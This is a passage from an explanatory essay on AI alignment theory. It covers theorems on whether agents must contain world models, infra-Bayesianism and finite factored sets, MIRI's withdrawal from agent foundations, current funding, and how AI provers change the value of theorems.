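An agent with only one goal may need to know far less. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) worked out how much an observer learns about the environment from being told the best policy for a single reward function. If the environment has n states and m actions, and every possible set of transition probabilities was equally likely beforehand, the observer learns exactly n log₂ m bits.

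The proof uses a symmetry between policies. With m actions and n states, the agent has mⁿ policies, one for each way of assigning an action to every state. Swapping the labels on the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, so every policy is best in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments to a fraction 1/mⁿ of the original set.

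With 20 states and 4 actions, this comes to 40 bits, while a full model would need 1,520 separate probabilities. Listing one action for each state also takes exactly 40 bits, so an agent can satisfy the theorem by storing that list and no predictions.

The results so far compare as follows:

| Result | What the agent must do well | Main assumptions | What its behaviour reveals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
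| Richens and Everitt | One decision, after any known change | The decision doesn't affect the relevant environment | The causal graph and its probabilities |
| *General agents contain world models* | Every goal up to some depth | Visible states, no randomizing | Each transition probability, approximately |
| Cifuentes | The same goals, with δ below 1/2 | States may be hidden, but goals refer to them | Each transition probability, approximately |
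| Khetarpal and colleagues | Most tasks up to some depth | Failures are independent | Transition probabilities for afforded actions |
| Nayebi, visible states | Bets on transitions, on average | Regret is small for the size of the environment | Transition probabilities, on average |
| Nayebi, hidden states | Bets on observations, on average | The bets include lotteries | Probabilities of those observations |
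| Harwood and colleagues | One reward function, perfectly | Visible states, all environments equally likely | n log₂ m bits about the environment |

A list of answers can also pass the more demanding tests. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 20 × 5 × 20 × 401 = 802,000 bets with 400 attempts. A table could store the correct button for each one, and the agent could act at random after pressing it. An observer could extract accurate transition probabilities from this agent. But no entry in the table is a probability, and the agent never consults anything like a model to work out the consequences of an action.

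Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they proved that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *Math for AI safety* makes the same point about the 2024 theorem, which "says nothing about how, or whether" the agent represents the model internally. It also lists recovering world models from behaviour as an open problem, because the 2024 method relies on unlimited, exact queries to the agent.

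The recovered model also describes the environment, not necessarily the agent's beliefs. An agent might know a great deal but plan so badly that it loses its bets, and the method could then miss what it knows. Richens and colleagues show that the same algorithm recovers the agent's own beliefs if its choices are nearly optimal according to those beliefs. But this result assumes that the agent has a model, which is what the original theorem was meant to prove.

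A further objection is that the bets are almost prediction questions. If an agent can reliably say whether an action will succeed more than k times in n attempts, it is not surprising that its answers reveal p. Harwood and colleagues find this class of goals unnatural, which is one reason they studied ordinary rewards instead. In defence of the bets, everyday choices sometimes have a similar form. *General agents contain world models* gives the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or look for an engineer, and should compare its chances of success at each. But one such choice reveals only which chance is greater. Recovering the probability itself takes a series of carefully graded choices, and few jobs would require an agent to get all of them right.

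The tasks therefore determine what the agent has to know. If nobody ever asks the robot about the key, it can forget which drawer the key is in. Nayebi accepts this, writing that "necessity is task-relative".

The theorems do establish that this kind of competence requires information about the environment, however the agent is designed or trained. Richens and colleagues infer that training an agent to handle many long tasks in a domain is at least as hard as learning how the domain works. That follows for tasks as demanding as those in the theorem, but it leaves open whether the agent will have a separate world model that someone could find and inspect.

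### Where the results came from

Most of the ideas in these proofs came from outside Wentworth's programme. Richens and Everitt started from questions about causal inference and how well learned systems transfer to new conditions. Their 2025 paper with colleagues starts from a long dispute in AI over whether intelligent behaviour needs internal representations. It cites Wentworth on a flaw in the good regulator theorem but does not present its own result as a selection theorem.

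The connection is closer in the later work. Nayebi calls the results selection theorems and credits Wentworth with the style of argument, although the central technique extends the bets of Richens and colleagues. Cifuentes, Harwood, Faustino and Altair worked at Dovetail, the group that studies the agent-like structure problem. Harwood and colleagues describe the need for a world model as one component of that problem, but they set aside how an agent is built. Cifuentes presents the work only as a stronger version of the 2025 theorem.

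## Have these theorems been checked, used or shown to matter for real AI systems?

Most of the ideas behind the world-model theorems came from outside Wentworth's programme, so at least one of its questions clearly interests other people. Infra-Bayesianism and finite factored sets still depend much more on their founders.

### Who has checked and extended the work

Infra-Bayesianism has few outside contributors, but one of its central papers has passed peer review. Appel and Kosoy published their general regret bounds in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, one of the main conferences on the mathematics of machine learning. Tian and colleagues had already studied one of their two test cases, reinforcement learning against an adversary, in 2021. By Matolcsi's distinction, a better bound on that problem is an "external" result, since other people were already asking the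 question. But reviewers at such a conference judge whether a theorem is correct, new and interesting to learning theorists, not whether it will make AI safer.

Kosoy and Pathak also point to similar ideas in mainstream work. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David study the prediction counterpart of robust bandits, in which the learner may guess any label that the true hypothesis allows. Other theorists study *smoothed adversaries*, which must draw outcomes from a distribution that isn't too concentrated on a few possibilities. The distributions such an adversary can choose from form a credal set, and this restriction makes learning from an adversarial sequence as easy as learning from random samples. The learner knows this credal set in advance, whereas in a robust bandit it has to find out which credal sets apply.

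The only known software comes from outside Kosoy's group. Aryal and colleagues, a team of fifteen in the SPAR research mentoring programme, released the code for their small infra-Bayesian agent and presented it at a workshop of a 2026 reinforcement learning conference. They report that it plays optimally in Newcomb's problem and in other games against a predictor, some of which require it to randomize. They describe it as the first implementation, six years after the theory appeared, and say that some of the work to extend it is under way.

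For finite factored sets, the outside evidence is mostly mathematical. Garrabrant wrote the 2021 paper alone, but *Factored space models* has six authors, and Mayer later proved the infinite version that Garrabrant had conjectured. Extending a theory in this way requires checking it closely. Garrabrant and colleagues had submitted their paper to the *Journal of Causal Inference* by December 2024, according to the bibliography of Mayer's *A Theory of Structural Independence*. Its reception there could show whether specialists in causality want the theory. A program that takes in data and returns an order of events would most help the theory spread among them, but none exists yet.

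Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that three people work full time on the learning-theoretic agenda, compared with 100 to 200 on reverse-engineering neural networks. These figures are approximate, since the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. The review's theory section has no separate entry for finite factored sets or selection theorems. It lists *Factored space models* as one of ten outputs in a neighbouring area, the study of how agents form concepts, and several members of Dovetail under agent foundations. With so few people involved, it is hard to tell whether the lack of outside use means that others looked at the work and found no use for it or that hardly anyone looked.

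### MIRI's withdrawal

MIRI's decision to end its agent foundations work is a more informative judgement, because its leaders knew the work well. Agent foundations became MIRI's focus in 2013, but from 2017 to 2020 the organization gave priority to more engineering-heavy research, which it later said had largely failed. In January 2024 MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over all research, though it still promised to invest in a range of research, including technical alignment. MIRI's June 2024 newsletter then announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month.

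The main reason was time. In the January update, MIRI's chief executive wrote that the field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some staff expected, and in an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AI reached roughly human-level generality. Policymakers had also been more receptive to warnings than MIRI had expected. According to the June newsletter, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had grown pessimistic about "this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI considered redirecting the team or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against both.

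Soares and Yudkowsky were pessimistic about nearly all technical alignment research, and thought people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting it. Their decision would therefore be weak evidence against agent foundations in particular if MIRI had not continued to sponsor some other alignment research. In the discussion of the newsletter, someone writing on MIRI's behalf explained that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations specifically to keep supporting it, but added that they were glad the field existed. None of these statements described the problems as vague or the theorems as wrong.

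Not everyone at MIRI agreed. A note in the January update argued that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the long run and that its experience in agent foundations could help it develop theoretical frameworks for regulation. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said that, in their personal opinion, the team had clearly been worthwhile and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. An outside commenter found the decision odd for an organization that wanted governments to halt AI development, arguing that a halt is useful only if somebody uses the extra time to work on such problems.

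The researchers had trouble finding new support. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of work for over a month and had opened a page for small donations. AFFINE, a new organization, applied for funding on behalf of several former members but received relatively little.

### Who pays for it now

Kosoy's group has been better funded. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated appeal on the funding site Manifund, Kosoy reported that the group had spent about $400,000 in the past year. The money came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, and from MIRI, two charitable funds and a donor lottery. Kosoy asked for enough to hire a third researcher for about a year, but raised nothing. Nobody commented on the appeal, so it is unclear whether donors objected to it or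 just didn't read it.

Kosoy and Pathak's 2026 paper acknowledges support from ARIA and from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose reviewers were very doubtful about MIRI's agenda in 2016. Coefficient Giving is now willing to fund this part of agent foundations, though that doesn't mean it accepts the case for the field as a whole.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also includes a question that builds on Kosoy's work in its research agenda, *Learning Theory*. The task is to find a class of hypotheses, weighted towards simple ones, for which a computer can find the best plan and calculate the regret in time polynomial in the length of the description. The aim is to get guarantees for agents that could run on the hardware of today's largest AI systems. In 2023, Matolcsi thought the theory needed something close to this. AISI lists the question among those on which it knows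 of no previous work.

Arb Research names AISI as one of the learning-theoretic agenda's funders. AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund backed by ARIA and others, which chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications. AISI's announcement gives three examples to show their range: an AI system designed to have no goals of its own, a project that applies the economics of incentives, and one that aims to make the training of neural networks more predictable. None of these three belongs to infra-Bayesianism, finite factored sets or selection theorems.

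These sums are small beside the money now going into alignment theory. In 2026, researchers from AISI's alignment team and the research group Timaeus founded a nonprofit called Resolution, originally called Sequent. Coefficient Giving has granted Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on how its hiring and computing needs develop. The total is 400 times what Kosoy's group spent in the year it reported, though Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

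### Are the theorems about the right things?

In its launch post, Resolution said that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. Resolution was arguing for a large new organization, and its claim covers all alignment theory, including work by some of its own founders. Still, nothing in the record of these three agendas contradicts the claim, and the theorems described so far don't show a developer what to change in the next training run.

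A critic can go further and argue that researchers made these agendas precise by switching to questions they could answer. Kosoy and Pathak's efficient learner works when the possible outcomes fill a ball, but planning is NP-hard for an ordinary finite list of outcomes. Garrabrant's definition of a clear counterfactual applies only after somebody has chosen the factors. Theorists who wanted to know whether agents must contain a search process have mostly proved results about world models instead. Each theorem is sound, but on this view it stops short of the difficulty that made people worry about AI systems, so the early critics' complaint that the work was vague has become a complaint that it isn't relevant.

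Such a critic might prefer a plan like Resolution's own. It starts from a training procedure that developers could adopt, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a human can judge questions too hard to answer unaided. The aim is to prove that, given certain assumptions about how training works, the procedure would almost never produce unsafe behaviour with enough training and data. Resolution does not expect to prove this for neural networks. It hopes to bring real training closer to the assumptions, and to gain some confidence even where they don't strictly hold. So its theorems will also be about idealized learners, but a developer would know which training procedure they were about.

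Kosoy replies that nobody can yet state the guarantee people want, because the theory it would belong to doesn't exist. An AI system that serves its users has to learn about their goals and behaviour while they learn about it, in a world that neither fully understands. This makes alignment partly a learning problem in which realizability fails.

Learning theorists usually respond to this failure with *agnostic* guarantees. The learner assumes nothing about the environment and tries to do as well as the best policy in some fixed class. Kosoy and Pathak argue that this approach fails where it is needed. Even for labelling examples, agnostic learning can be computationally intractable in natural cases where the realizable version is easy. In a bandit problem, the guarantee is useless for a large class of policies, for the same reason that Exp3 fails with too many arms. In reinforcement learning,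 the agnostic version usually needs an impossible amount of data. If they are right, guarantees for an agent among other agents require a different definition of success, and the worst case under a partly specified law is one candidate.

Bandits are a reasonable place to test the definition because they are the simplest problems in which a learner acts and sees the results. A definition that could not be met there would be unlikely to be met in harder problems. The definition could have failed this test, and its efficient version did fail for cubes and simplices. Kosoy's plan goes on to agents that reason about their own computations, which might also deal with traps, and to groups of agents that learn about one another. It also includes a theory of how learners exploit the way real-world patterns are built from simpler parts. Kosoy hopes this theory will either explain why deep learning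 generalizes so well or lead to rival algorithms with proper guarantees. The eventual goal is to prove that an alignment method works under clearly stated assumptions.

This is a good argument for developing a theory of learning without realizability, but a weaker one for this particular theory, because the new guarantee is achievable partly by requiring less, as in Matolcsi's hot stove example. Kosoy and Pathak call their paper "a small step" towards efficient learners of the kind alignment needs.

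Much of the disagreement is about how much time there is. Few people would object to three researchers starting with bandit problems if they had fifty years. Resolution thinks superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and MIRI gave up on this kind of work because it expected the results to come too late. Resolution still lists agent foundations among its areas of interest. It expects that some ideas from such long-term programmes could be applied sooner, on top of existing language models, but it gives no example from these three agendas.

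### What a theorem shows when proofs are cheap

AI systems may shorten the wait. Resolution's case for automating alignment research rests partly on recent progress in mathematics, including the refutation of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The clearest example from these agendas is the √T regret bound that GPT-6 Astra found for Kosoy and Pathak.

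In that case, Kosoy and Pathak had stated the problem, and the model found a better algorithm for it. They already had a matching lower bound, so they could see at once that the new rate was the best possible, up to logarithmic factors. Stating a problem exactly lets a researcher give it to a prover and recognize the answer, a practical benefit that nobody was counting on in 2016.

Some of the open questions in these agendas are ready for this treatment, and others aren't:

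| Open question | Could a prover start on it now? |
| --- | --- |
| Can a polynomial-time learner achieve √T regret in Appel and Kosoy's reinforcement learning setting? | Yes |
| Can a computer always decide whether an orthogonality database implies a given order? | Yes |
| Does any mathematical setting support the full infra-Bayesian logic? | Yes, once someone fixes the list of requirements |
| Will two physicalist agents in one universe end up with similar beliefs? | No, because "end up with" has no general definition |
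| Must a system that robustly steers the world contain a search process? | No, because nobody has defined the structure to look for |

The last two matter most to the goals of their agendas. A faster prover will not help with them until somebody finds the right definitions, and Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Its founders think today's models have much less judgement about definitions than the best human researchers.

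When a difficult proof took months, its existence showed that capable mathematicians had thought the statement worth the effort. If a model can prove a result overnight, the proof is much weaker evidence of that. It also becomes easy to prove dozens of theorems about a definition itself, the kind of result Matolcsi called "internal". The number of theorems an agenda has produced should therefore count for less than it once did.

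Other evidence about a statement is still useful. One kind is that the statement includes something people already had good reason to use, as Garrabrant's theorem includes d-separation and robust bandits include ordinary linear ones. Another is that someone outside the group wants the answer, as AISI does for its question about priors. Kosoy and Pathak's hardness proofs are also informative, however they found them, because they would presumably have preferred a different result.

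Provers should also help researchers find bad statements sooner. Kosoy's conjecture that an ideal policy reveals its goals was public before a reader noticed that it was false. An author could now ask a model to look for counterexamples before publishing. Resolution values theory partly because a proof filters out false progress much better than an experiment does. It adds that its theories will simplify so much that even a formal proof will leave some doubt, which experiments can reduce. It also warns that models make mistakes, which are hardest to catch in work that depends on research taste.

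All this weakens MIRI's argument from time, but only for problems that someone has already stated precisely. Choosing the problems is the part of the work that researchers can least easily delegate. One commenter on the June 2024 newsletter had wanted to keep the team together so that its research would be ready when AI systems could help with it. Such systems now exist, but the same progress has left less time to use them.
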